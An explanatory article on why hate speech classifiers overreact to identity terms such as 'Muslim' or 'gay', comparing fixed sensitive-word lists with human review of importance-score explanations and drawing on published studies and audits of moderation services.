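# Human review of text classifier explanations as an alternative to fixed lists of sensitive words

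## Why text classifiers overreact to certain words, and how explanations show it

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "not spam". News sites and social networks use classifiers to find hateful or toxic comments among the millions that people post. A classifier learns from examples that people have labeled by hand. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its predictions match those labels reasonably well. The trained classifier then gives each new text a probability, say 0.80 for "hateful", and the site flags any text that scores above a threshold, often 0.5.

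The best-documented cases of text classifiers overreacting to certain words involve identity terms, which name a social group, such as "Muslim", "gay" or "woman". *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "As a Muslim woman, I agree", which a hate speech detector can flag only because it contains two identity terms. Developers usually respond by choosing a fixed list of sensitive words before training and reducing the influence of those words on the model. The alternative is to show people which words the model relied on, let them mark the ones it should not have relied on, and train the model on these corrections. This requires finding out which words the model relied on, which is not easy with a neural network.

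### How a harmless word comes to predict hate

A model trained to predict labels learns to use any word that helps with the prediction. Suppose that 85% of the training texts containing "Muslim" are labeled "hateful". If the model had no information except that the word was present, it would minimize its expected error by predicting 0.85. Other words can lower the prediction, but those in "As a Muslim woman, I agree" do little to lower it, because "as", "a", "I" and "agree" appear in every sort of text. The identity term therefore determines the prediction. "Muslim" is a spurious word in this example, which means that it is associated with a label in the training data without being a reason for it.

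The 85% figure is realistic. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that in HateXplain, a research dataset of online posts, 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for marginalised groups were labelled as hate.

Part of the skew comes from how researchers gather data. Hateful posts are rare in a random sample, so dataset builders search for keywords they expect hateful posts to contain, and those keywords then appear throughout the dataset. Attanasio and colleagues report a measure of this selection bias for three hate speech datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1 where anything above 0.7 counts as high. All three score between 0.85 and 0.89. In one of them, a collection of English tweets, 88% of the training examples are hateful, which leaves few harmless uses of any word to learn from. When one author wrote most of the hateful examples, a model can also do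 well by learning that person's vocabulary. In a well-known Twitter dataset that Hartmann and colleagues discuss, a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets, and a single author wrote 90% of the racist ones.

Better models alone do not remove the problem. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is trained on general English text and then trained further on labelled examples for a particular task. In one case from Attanasio and colleagues, a BERT classifier still classified a message as hateful because of the word "Girl", even though the words "adore" and "you" should have shown that it was not.

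### How to compute an importance score

An importance score measures how much one word pushed the model towards its prediction for one text. An explanation is the set of scores for all the words in a text, which a reviewer usually sees as highlighting of varying strength. Below, f(x) is the probability the model gives to the label "hateful" for text x, and s(w) is the importance score of word w.

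**Occlusion** is the simplest method. Run the model on the full text, delete one word, run it again, and take the difference:

s(w) = f(x) − f(x without w)

Suppose a classifier gives the running example a probability of 0.80. Removing "Muslim" lowers the probability to 0.30, so "Muslim" scores 0.50. Removing "agree" lowers it only to 0.78, so "agree" scores 0.02. A negative score means removing the word raises the probability. The method runs the classifier once on the whole text and once more for each word, seven in this case.

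Occlusion can badly underestimate the influence of two words when either has the same effect alone. In another classifier, for example, either identity term might be enough to trigger a flag. Deleting "Muslim" leaves "As a woman, I agree" and lowers the probability only from 0.80 to 0.76. Deleting "woman" instead lowers it to 0.77. Both words appear to have little effect, with scores of 0.04 and 0.03, although deleting them together would lower the probability to 0.10.

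**Sampling and occlusion**, which Jin and colleagues proposed in 2019, deals with this by varying the neighbouring words as well. To score "Muslim", a language model first proposes replacements for the words around it, giving variants such as "As a Muslim teacher, I agree" or "For a Muslim reader, I agree". For each variant, the procedure runs the classifier with and without "Muslim". The score is the average difference over K variants:

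s(w) = (1/K) × Σ [f(variant) − f(variant without w)]

Because "woman" is missing from many of the variants, it can no longer mask the effect of "Muslim". This method requires many more runs of the model for every word, plus a language model to supply the replacements.

**Gradient methods** delete nothing. A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding e, before doing anything else. The gradient g records how fast f(x) would change if one nudged those numbers slightly, and a single backward pass through the network yields it for every word at once. One variant uses the length of g as the score. This shows that the prediction is sensitive to a word but not in which direction. Another multiplies the gradient by the embedding, s(w) = e · g, which gives a sign. Both look only at tiny changes around the actual text, and the gradient can be almost flat where the model is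 already very sure of itself. Integrated gradients therefore start from a blank input b, move in small steps to the real embedding, and average the gradient along the way:

s(w) = (e − b) · (average of g between b and e)

The scores of all the words then add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the blank input.

**LIME**, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, imitates the model with a simpler one. It makes many versions of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results:

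f(version) ≈ c + s₁z₁ + s₂z₂ + … + sₙzₙ

Here c is a constant, each z is 1 if the word is present in that version and 0 if it is missing, and the coefficients s are the importance scores. Versions close to the original text get more weight in the fitting. The running example has six words and so only 64 possible versions, but a long comment has too many to test, so LIME uses a sample, and two runs may produce somewhat different scores. A related method, SHAP, gives each word its average effect over combinations of the other words. LIME, SHAP and occlusion need only the model's inputs and outputs, so an outsider can apply them to a commercial service whose internals are secret, whereas computing gradients requires access to the network itself.

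None of these numbers shows whether the model was right to rely on a word. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) points out that such methods detect a correlation between a word and the output but leave the user to work out why it exists. A score of 0.50 for "Muslim" is a fault in the running example, but it may be appropriate in a threat against Muslims, since many definitions of hate speech depend on whether the target is a protected group. Someone has to read the sentence to judge. Averaging a word's scores over all the texts that contain it gives a dataset-level explanation, which is quicker to inspect but hides this difference between contexts.

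### Measures of bias

Attanasio and colleagues work with a definition of unintended bias from 2018: a model has it if it performs better on comments with some identity terms than on comments with others. For overreaction the basic measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags:

FPR = harmless texts flagged ÷ all harmless texts

Computing the rate separately for the texts that contain each identity term t, and adding up the distances from the overall rate, gives the false positive rate difference:

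FPRD = Σ |FPRₜ − FPR|

Researchers often compute this measure on artificial sentences. They fill templates such as "I love all ___" and "I hate all ___" with one identity term after another, so that every term appears equally often in hateful and harmless contexts and any difference must come from the term. Because the measure is a sum, it grows with the number of terms, so results from tests with different word lists are not comparable.

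Group disparity works on whole social groups instead of single words. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, compute it as the summed distance of each group's rate from the average of the groups:

Disparity = Σ |FPR of group − average FPR of all groups|

If the false positive rates are 30% for texts about Muslims, 20% for texts about Jews and 10% for texts about Christians, the average is 20% and the disparity is 20 percentage points. The same formula works for accuracy or for the share of hateful texts that the model misses. A low disparity does not guarantee a good classifier, since one that wrongly flags half of all harmless comments about every group has a disparity of zero.

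Individual unfairness asks how much the prediction for one text changes when another group takes the place of the one it names:

IU(x) = |f(x) − average of f(x with the group swapped)|

If "As a Muslim woman, I agree" gets a probability of 0.80, the version with "Jewish" 0.60 and the version with "Christian" 0.30, the swapped versions average 0.45 and the individual unfairness is the difference, 0.35. Because this measure uses probabilities, it includes a shift from 0.10 to 0.30, which would not affect the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.5.

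### From editable word weights to neural networks

People were correcting text classifiers through explanations well before neural networks became dominant. The earliest studies surveyed in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) date from 2009. In one, Stumpf and colleagues had people comment on the words behind an email sorter's decisions. Like most early systems, the sorter used naive Bayes, which combines a separate weight for each pairing of word and label. Showing these weights fully explains the model, and a user can correct it by changing one. Burr Settles's DUALIST system (2011) asked people to label single words as well as whole documents, and its users built classifiers close to the best of the time in a few minutes. By 2015, Kulesza and colleagues had users adjust a topic classifier's word weights directly.

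A neural network has no single weight for each word that a person could edit, since the effect of a word depends on all the others. LIME avoids this problem because it can explain any model without access to its internals. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers LIME explanations for ten predictions of a newsgroup classifier and asked which words should not have mattered. They deleted those words from the training data and retrained the model. They did this for three rounds, and the model did better on new data after each. Their classifier was still a support vector machine, an older and simpler design than a neural network. Researchers began applying such corrections to neural text classifiers around 2020. That year, Kennedy and colleagues also used importance scores to enforce a fixed list of identity terms in BERT. But of the fifteen studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni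 selected, only two, both from 2021, used pretrained language models such as BERT.

### Whether current moderation models still overreact

Commercial moderation services also overreact to certain words, as the research models discussed above do. In 2024 Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to the services of OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective API. They computed SHAP scores for the texts that each service got wrong. For OpenAI's service, the five words that contributed most to false positives on ToxiGen, a largely machine-written dataset, were "gay", "kill", "Chinese", "Muslim" and "Christians". For Google's, 26 of the top 50 were identity terms. The researchers also swapped the group named in a sentence without changing the rest. The word "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 over its majority counterpart.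 The overreaction was not uniform, since OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test and words for Latin American people often scored slightly lower than "white".

The number of harmless texts a site flags also depends on its threshold. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, found that all but one of their detectors flagged large numbers of harmless machine-written texts about gay people. Perspective API caught 87 hateful texts in this category but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, such as "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight". The problem disappeared with the thresholds of an earlier study. The scores for such sentences are probably close to the threshold. If so, the word "gay" still raises the scores, and the site's settings determine whether the texts are flagged.

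Platforms are moving from dedicated classifiers to large language models, which are given the moderation policy in a prompt. Small language models are not obviously fairer than dedicated classifiers. On comments from news sites, Wang and colleagues measured a false positive disparity across religions of 21.1 points for Qwen3-4B, a prompted model, and 5.8 points for a BERT classifier. However, the disparity in missed hate was far larger for BERT.

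In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested eleven prompted models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier. Within both the commercial and the open group, larger models tended to flag fewer harmless comments. Offensive words alone don't explain the false positives, since about half of GPT-4o's contained none, and GPT-3.5 Turbo classified the comment "Yes you are." as toxic. When the researchers put a topic cue in front of a comment, the false positive rate changed. A reviewer who sees only highlighted words could easily miss this kind of association with a topic.

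In the most direct test of recent models, *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four prompted models, all from Chinese providers, 421 sentence templates, each filled in turn with seven groups. In the raw results, one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of this gap came from the test material, since 8 of the 13 false positives were reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group use among themselves, and the test set has those only for some groups. On identical sentences, the excess shrank to 3.6 points, and most other groups and models showed hardly any.

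Two of the models still made the opposite error. They missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 points, and tended to describe them as personal dislike. Adding a definition of hate speech that names sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. On this evidence, a current large model would probably not flag "As a Muslim woman, I agree", although only 96 of the templates were harmless and template sentences are tidier than real comments. Overreaction is now mainly a problem in smaller classifiers, including those that organisations train themselves, which are also the models that can be corrected through training.

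Western models have not been tested in quite the same way. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with the human raters of a large hate speech dataset, and found systematic differences in how the group a comment targets affects the rating. This shows sensitivity to identity, but not necessarily to the identity term itself.

Slurs are still the clearest case of a single word overriding its context. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and Perspective API on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, which members of the communities concerned had judged to be reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement with the community ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. WildGuard, a moderation model built for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.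 The researchers then added a line to the policy of another model, Google's ShieldGemma, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The instruction made the model more lenient towards the slurs in general, but no better at telling the two uses apart.

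## How fixed lists of sensitive words are used, and where they fail

In hate speech detection, a sensitive-word list consists mostly of identity terms. Developers can use the list to add harmless training texts that contain the words, delete the words from every text, or penalise the model for giving the words high importance scores.

### Balancing the data with harmless examples

Researchers at Jigsaw balanced the training data of a classifier for toxic comments on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) report in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that early versions of the classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. They listed 51 common identity terms and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of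 comments overall, and "queer" was five times as frequent in toxic comments as overall. "Atheist" and "feminist" showed no such skew.

For the most skewed terms, the researchers added harmless texts containing the term until the proportion of toxic texts among those with the term matched that of the whole dataset. For example, if 10% of all comments are toxic but 50 of the 100 comments containing "queer" are toxic, adding 400 harmless texts with the word brings its proportion down to 50 in 500, or 10%. They did this separately for each range of text lengths because toxic comments tend to be short. If all the added texts were long, the model could learn that a listed word is harmless only in long texts.

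The researchers took the new texts from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless. They checked 1,000 texts by hand, and 99.5% were harmless. After they added 4,620 texts to 127,820 labelled comments, the false positive rate difference on template sentences fell by 29%. It rose by 5% in a control model that received 4,620 random Wikipedia texts, so the improvement came from the listed words and not from the extra data. On ordinary comments, the model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, barely changed, going from 0.960 to 0.959.

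Most of the disparity remained, however, and the test probably overstates the gain. Attanasio and colleagues object that balancing has an unfair advantage when the test templates contain the same identity terms as the added texts, which was largely the case here. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) found balancing effective against identity bias, but adding toxic examples raised the false positive rate while reducing the number of missed toxic comments. Suitable texts can also be hard to find because they must match in identity term, label and even length. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) therefore assigns different weights to the existing training texts instead, which reduced bias about as well as balancing on three datasets.

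### Deleting the listed words

If developers delete the listed words from the training texts and from every new text, those words cannot affect the model's predictions. "As a Muslim woman, I agree" becomes "As a, I agree". But deletion also removes the target of a hateful sentence. "I hate all Muslims" becomes "I hate all", which no longer shows that the writer hates a religious group.

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, measured this drawback on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They deleted random subsets of a list of 25 identity terms from a simple model based only on which words a post contains. The model then flagged fewer harmless news articles but became worse at finding hate speech. With all 25 terms deleted, accuracy on harmless news rose from 75.6% to 89.7%, and F1 fell from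 59.6 to 53.4. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful texts that the model flags.

A softer version hides each listed word only half the time during training. Zueva, Kabirova and Kalaidin (2020), in *Reducing Unintended Identity Bias in Russian Hate Speech Detection*, tried this on 100,000 comments from a Russian social network. Their bias score, which is higher when the model separates toxic from harmless comments equally well for all groups, rose only from 0.60 to 0.61, while F1 dropped from 71 to 65. Adding 25,000 texts that a language model had written from listed words instead raised the bias score to 0.65 and F1 to 74. Combining the two methods raised them to 0.67 and 76. Hiding the words apparently helps only when the model also gets harmless examples.

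### Penalising their importance scores

The method that Kennedy and colleagues proposed leaves the words in the text and changes how the model uses them. A model normally learns by minimising a classification loss L′, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. They added a second term:

L = L′ + α × Σ s(w)²

The sum runs over every word w in the text that is also in S, the sensitive-word list. The word's importance score is s(w), and α sets the strength of the penalty. The added term is an explanation penalty, which grows as importance scores move away from what people marked. Here the target is zero for every listed word.

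Suppose "Muslim" has a score of 2.0 and "woman" a score of 0.5 in the sentence "As a Muslim woman, I agree". (Scores can exceed 1 because the researchers computed them from the model's raw output, before its conversion to a probability.) The squares add up to 4.25, so the penalty is 0.425 with α = 0.1 and 4.25 with α = 1. The classification loss for giving this harmless sentence a hate probability of 0.80 is about 1.6. At the higher setting, relying less on "Muslim" therefore reduces the model's total loss fastest. Because the scores are squared, a score of a given size adds the same penalty whether the word raises or lowers the probability of hate.

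The scores came from sampling and occlusion, so a high score means the word pushes the prediction towards "hateful" in many contexts. The penalty suppresses this general effect, but a group's name can still affect the prediction when it appears with an insult.

The researchers trained BERT on 24,353 Gab posts, of which 2,027 were hateful, and tested it on 1,586 others. They repeated the experiment with sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, using only 10 of the 25 words. To see how the models treat identity terms elsewhere, they also collected 12,500 New York Times articles in which the 25 words appeared equally often. They assumed none of these articles was hate speech, so they counted any flag as a false positive. Plain BERT flagged an article that described "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred" in Africa as "black against black". The results below are averages over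 ten training runs.

| Model | Gab: F1 | Gab: recall | Gab: accuracy on harmless news | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: accuracy on harmless news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 67.9 | 66.8 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 92.3 |
| Listed words deleted | 63.4 | 60.1 | 89.8 | 54.6 | 92.5 |
| Mild penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 69.0 | 83.2 | 55.6 | 93.9 |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 66.7 | 69.4 | 90.1 | 55.0 | 95.4 |

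On Gab, deletion and the strong penalty are almost equally accurate on harmless news, and both cut the false positive rate from 22% to about 10%. Deletion lowers F1 by 4.5 points, though, and the strong penalty by only 1.2. The difference is mainly in recall, because a model misses more hate speech when the words that name the target are deleted. The mild penalty removes only about a quarter of the false positives but does not reduce F1. F1 was 1.6 points higher, but this is less than the usual variation between runs of plain BERT, so it may not be a real gain. Developers can thus choose how much detection to give up for fewer false positives, and they give up less with the penalty than with deletion. However, this depends on which scores the penalty uses. With plain occlusion, even α = 0.1 gave an F1 of 64.1 and a news accuracy of 89.4%, which is close to deletion.

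A later experiment on Gab was less favourable. In *Power of Explanations*, Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022) trained BERT with the same list and α = 0.1, and F1 fell from 48.6 to 44.9. Only 10% of their test posts were hateful, against 23% in the original test, which partly explains the lower scores overall but not why the penalty hurt performance in only one of the two experiments. Cai and colleagues suspect that applying the penalty throughout training keeps the model from finding the best solution. Results across sites were also mixed. With the strong penalty, Kennedy and colleagues found that F1 fell from 42.8 to 39.2 for a model trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, but rose from 53.8 to 56.8 in the other direction.

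They also ranked words by average importance before and after training with the penalty. "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places and "jews" by 773, while "poisoned", "blamed" and "infection" moved into the top 20. They take this as a sign that the model had learned to recognise dehumanising language. But "stayed", which rose by 5,606 places, and "ought" also entered the top 20. Neither is a better reason to label a text "hateful" than the words on the list, so the penalty may have replaced some spurious words with others.

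### The list as a single human review

The 25 words came from a human review of a model. Kennedy and colleagues first trained a logistic regression, which gives every word one fixed weight, on the Gab posts. They then went through the words with the highest weights and picked out those that identify a group, among them "muslim", "women", "gay", "democrat" and "race". The ranking served the same purpose as a dataset-level explanation, and picking a word from it amounted to a judgment that the model should rely less on that word.

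But they reviewed the logistic regression only once, and the model they corrected was BERT, which had not learned exactly the same associations. When Cai and colleagues computed importance scores for BERT on Gab, "race" and "brown" had little influence, although both are on the list. "Immigrant" and "liberal" are not on it but contributed strongly to wrong flags. Their automatic detector selected only 12 of the 25 words on the list. That count understates the list's quality, because the detector looked only for words behind wrong predictions. It left out "homosexual" and "transgender", which the model also misused, but mostly in posts that really were hateful.

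Cai and colleagues point out that the associations can change even with the random numbers used to start a training run. A reviewer who looks at the trained model can notice such changes, but a list from an earlier model stays the same.

### Groups missing from the list

A list can contain only the terms its makers think of. *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022) presents HolisticBias, a much larger set of descriptors for testing language models, but acknowledges that the set is certainly missing many identity terms and does not cover combinations such as "homeless and disabled".

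Attanasio and colleagues tested what happens when a relevant term is missing. They trained BERT to detect misogyny in English tweets and applied the penalty with 24 terms from the earlier list. On template sentences about women, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.78. When they took "woman" and "women" off the list, AUC fell to 0.69, slightly below plain BERT. F1 on hateful tweets was 70 for plain BERT, 60 with the full list and 44 with the incomplete one. The missing words alone can hardly explain this result. Penalising "Muslim" or "Jewish" should make little difference to tweets about women, so the model should have performed about as well as plain BERT. The researchers also report that results with the penalty varied widely between training runs, which probably accounts for part of the drop.

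Correcting the words on a list can also affect related words outside it, because BERT gives related words similar embeddings. Cai and colleagues found that penalising "muslims" and "islam" also lowered the score of "islamic". This can compensate for a few missing words when a group already has others on the list, but it is unlikely to help a group that has none. It can also change the influence of words that nobody meant to correct, so Cai and colleagues recommend keeping lists short.

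Gaps in a list are harder to notice when researchers also use lists for testing. Hartmann and colleagues matched 34 identity words to Jigsaw's template sentences and found no match for disability, so they could not draw firm conclusions about disabled people. The templates contain "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed", but none of these was among the 34 words. Hartmann and colleagues also found in their audit that "Israeli" and "Mohammed" contributed to false positives, and a list limited to the usual names of religions would miss both words.

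### Spurious words that name no group

Adding more identity terms to a list does not help with other kinds of words that a classifier wrongly associates with abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined a popular Twitter dataset with many sexist tweets about female football commentators, where "football", "sport", "announcer" and "commentator" appear almost only in abusive tweets. They trained a classifier on this dataset and collected 500 new tweets mentioning football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them, of which at most 5% were abusive. In another dataset, "Hollywood" was among the best predictors of abuse because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. In a third, common Arabic personal names were among the best predictors.

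They then reviewed the 100 words most strongly associated with abuse in the Twitter dataset and removed 25 they considered unrelated to it. F1 on the dataset's own tweets fell from 80.5 to 74.7. The classifier did not necessarily become worse at recognising abuse, since part of its earlier score came from an association between abuse and sport that hardly exists elsewhere. The same caution applies to the F1 scores on Gab. When a model is tested on posts from the site it was trained on, any association that holds on that site raises the model's score, including the one between "Muslim" and hate.

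The review by Wiegand and colleagues was no larger than the one that produced the 25 identity terms. They found "football" because they asked whether a word has anything to do with abuse, not whether it names a group.

Avoiding keyword searches when collecting data reduces the problem but does not remove it. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, chose four datasets collected in other ways and still found that "people" and "RT", which marks a retweet, predicted hate. When they used only the spurious identity terms to correct the model, it became fairer on other platforms but less reliable overall. Identity terms and other spurious words probably need different treatment.

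### Upkeep and other languages

The words that a model wrongly relies on differ from site to site. Ramponi and Tonelli found mainly words about race among the strongest predictors of hate on Stormfront, words about religion on Gab, and a wider mixture on Reddit and Twitter. Kennedy and colleagues had to cut their list from 25 words to 10 when they moved from Gab to Stormfront. The words also change over time as new groups become targets and writers invent new names for old ones. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services missed hateful texts that referred to a group by a name the services did not recognise. Each word added to a list requires another round of training, and data balancing also requires a new set of harmless texts.

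Translating a list is not enough for a new language. Attanasio and colleagues translated the English terms with Google Translate, kept both masculine and feminine forms, and used the translated list to train an Italian misogyny classifier. Its AUC on template sentences was 0.46, compared with 0.47 without the penalty. This result is weak evidence about the translation itself, because every method they tried on the Italian data scored below 0.50, the score expected from guessing.

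The Russian list shows more directly why translation fails. Zueva and colleagues compiled 214 words by hand, including *chekh*, which means "Czech" but is also a derogatory word for a Chechen, and *pyshka*, which means a doughnut or a plump person. No one would find these words by translating an English list. The Russian list also contains "admin" and "mother", which do not name a protected group but often appear in abuse on Russian sites. Zueva and colleagues wanted to extend the list automatically and suggested looking at which words trigger the classifier, which would in effect be a second review.

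### One decision for every context

A list entry applies to every text that contains the word. "White" and "black" are on the list for Gab, but they can refer to paint or coffee as well as to people. Dixon and colleagues give this pair as an example of a problem their method does not solve, because it works on individual words. They hoped later methods would need no list of identity terms.

The penalty of Kennedy and colleagues also pushes the score for "Muslim" toward zero both in "As a Muslim woman, I agree" and in a threat against Muslims, where the word may be part of the reason for the label. Sampling and occlusion reduces this problem because it leaves the model free to use combinations of words, but the list doesn't show which combinations matter. A reviewer who sees the whole sentence can mark "Muslim" as a wrong reason for the label in the first text and leave it unmarked in the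 second.

Neither a list nor a penalty on listed words helps when a hateful text contains no listed word. Kennedy and colleagues give the example of a Gab post that defends Donald Trump's insult to Haiti, El Salvador and Africa as simply the truth. Understanding the post requires connecting two sentences and knowing something about the world.

### The case for lists

Lists are still attractive because they need little human work. Picking 25 words from a ranking takes far less time than reading explanations for hundreds of texts, and the resulting penalty cut false positives on news by more than half. The words can also be reused for another model, although they may not fit it as well. If a small site wants its classifier to stop flagging "gay" and "Muslim", a list may remove the worst errors with very little work.

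A list is also consistent. Two reviewers may disagree about whether the model should have relied on "Muslim" in a particular comment, and the same reviewer may decide differently on different days. With a list, the developers decide once. This consistency is useful for a rule meant to hold everywhere, such as one that the name of a religion alone must never lead to a flag. It is less useful for "white" or "black", where the right answer depends on the sentence.

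Auditors can read a list in a few minutes, see which groups it omits and ask the developers why. They can also trace an error to a particular term. *I'm sorry to hear that* gives this as an advantage of word lists in general, and adds that researchers can more easily track other properties of the words, such as their frequency. Hundreds of individual marks on highlighted sentences are much harder for an outsider to check.

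Commercial services also provide some indirect evidence. Hartmann and colleagues sorted a sample of false positives by cause and found that neutral sentences with an identity term made up 6% of those from Perspective API and between 15% and 27% for the other four services. Dixon and colleagues developed data balancing at Jigsaw, which makes Perspective API, so that work may explain the low share. Hartmann and colleagues could not test this because they had no access to the training data.

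Finally, a list can protect groups whose names a reviewer of explanations would rarely see. "Bisexual" appeared in only 0.03% of the Wikipedia comments, or about 40 of them. Someone who reads a few hundred explanations will probably never see the word, but someone writing a list can include it before the model makes any mistakes.

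## What reviewers see, what they mark and how far they agree

When reviewers correct an explanation, they are usually judging what one trained model did with a word in a text, rather than the word itself, as they would for a fixed list. The value of a correction depends on which texts the reviewer sees, how the screen shows the importance scores, and what a mark is supposed to mean. *XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) describes a web tool of the same name that covers the whole process.

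A developer loads a trained classifier and its training texts into XMD, which computes importance scores with a gradient method. The reviewer sees one text at a time. The upper half of the screen shows the text with its correct label from the dataset, and the lower half shows the same text with the model's prediction and the important words highlighted. Clicking a word opens a menu. "Remove" means the model should rely less on the word, "add" means it should rely more on it, and "reset" cancels the mark. The reviewer leaves all other words unmarked. XMD turns each mark into a target for the importance score, 0 for "remove" and 1 for "add", and retrains the model towards these targets. In Lee and colleagues' example, the text "All muslims are terrorists and need to be deported from this country" is labelled "hate", and the reviewer marks "muslims" with "remove".

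### Choosing the texts

Reviewers can't read explanations for a whole training set, so someone has to choose which texts they see. A random sample shows how the model usually behaves but contains few errors. If a model misclassifies 5% of texts, a reviewer who reads 200 random ones will find about ten mistakes.

IFAN, a similar tool that Mosca, Dementieva and colleagues (2023) built, can also draw a random text from those the model got wrong. Reviewers can type in their own texts too, which partly makes up for the rarity of words such as "bisexual", but only if the reviewer thinks to test them.

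Errors also differ in the model's confidence, which is the probability it gave its own prediction. Mosca and colleagues had three people review 24 posts about Jews that a BERT classifier had misclassified, 12 with the most confidence and 12 with the least. One confident error was "how long will jews be a majority in israel", which the model classified as toxic with a probability of 0.88. The least confident errors had probabilities between 0.50 and 0.57, so a slightly different threshold would have changed many of them. Confident errors are therefore better for finding strong false associations.

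But only 8 of the 24 posts were harmless posts that the model had flagged, and 6 of these were among the confident errors. The other 16 were toxic posts that it had missed. Reviewers who want to reduce overreaction should therefore filter by type of error as well as by confidence. Some labels are also doubtful. For example, one post labelled toxic only asks which non-Jewish group Jews marry most often. If that label is wrong, the model made no mistake, and the reviewer should correct the label instead of a word.

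Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that Ribeiro and colleagues picked texts for review whose explanations repeated each other as little as possible, and that Teso and Kersting (2019) picked unlabelled texts from which the model was likely to learn most. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also suggest explaining a whole group of predictions at once, such as all false positives, which none of the studies they surveyed had tried. This looks well suited to finding words the classifier overreacts to, because ranking words over the false positives alone would leave out the texts where a high score for "Muslim" may be justified.

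### Highlighted texts or a ranking of words

XMD also offers a dataset-level explanation, which is a ranking of words. Clicking a word brings up all the texts that contain it, and "remove" sets the target to 0 in each of them. One click has the same effect as one entry on a sensitive-word list, except that the reviewer knows the model uses the word and can read the texts before deciding. But when Lee and colleagues tested this view on hate speech, they used a ready-made set of identity terms instead of a reviewer's marks, so their accuracy results do not measure how well people choose from such a ranking.

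Nine people who tried IFAN rated its highlighted texts 3.88 out of 5 on average and its lists of top words 3.2. Nine people are too few to settle which display is better, and their ratings don't measure how well either display helps people find errors. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that most studies had used explanations of single texts. Rankings for complex models leave out much of how the model works, and FIND, which used only dataset-level explanations, helped more with obvious faults such as gender bias than with subtle ones.

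A cut-off for highlighting can also hide words that affect the classifier's output. IFAN highlights a word only if its LIME score is above 0.1, which keeps the screen readable. With occlusion scores, which are calculated by removing one word at a time, the same cut-off could leave two identity terms unmarked when either alone is enough to trigger a flag, because removing one leaves the other in place. LIME is less prone to this because it removes several words at a time.

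Reviewers may not correct every error even when the display is complete. According to research collected by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, people concentrate on the few words that surprise them most and ignore the rest. A reviewer will probably notice "football" among the reasons for calling a tweet abusive but may miss a spurious word that sounds plausible. Lay people are also bad at judging how much to adjust an importance score, which is a good reason to let them choose only between less, more and no change.

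### Why one tool shows only correct predictions

In its single-text view, XMD shows only texts that the model classified correctly. The importance scores measure how strongly each word pushes the model towards the predicted label, whereas the reviewer marks reasons for the correct label, and these labels are the same only when the prediction is right. If the model wrongly flagged "As a Muslim woman, I agree" and the reviewer added "agree" as a sign that the comment is harmless, the tool would raise the score of "agree" towards "hateful" and make the error worse. Removing a word avoids this problem because a target score of 0 means the same for both labels, so the dataset-level view can include wrong predictions when the reviewer removes a word.

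The restriction is a serious drawback in this application because it excludes every harmless text that the model wrongly flags. If the model flags "As a Muslim woman, I agree", the comment will never appear in the single-text view. The reviewer will mostly see a high score for "Muslim" in hateful posts, where the case for removing the word is weakest. A tool could avoid this by computing the scores for the correct label, or by allowing only "remove" marks on wrong predictions.

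### What it means that a model should not rely on a word

Ramponi and Tonelli use a common definition of hate speech, under which the target must be a protected group or a person attacked for belonging to one. If "muslims" is changed to "landlords" in the sentence about deportation, the sentence is still hostile but is no longer hate speech, because landlords are not a protected group. The word "muslims" is therefore part of the reason for the label, but the reviewer in the XMD example removes it.

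The mark could mean that "muslims" alone must not be enough for a flag, which is hard to dispute. It could also mean that the word should make no difference in this sentence, which contradicts the definition. A target score of 0 enforces the second meaning, even if the reviewer meant the first.

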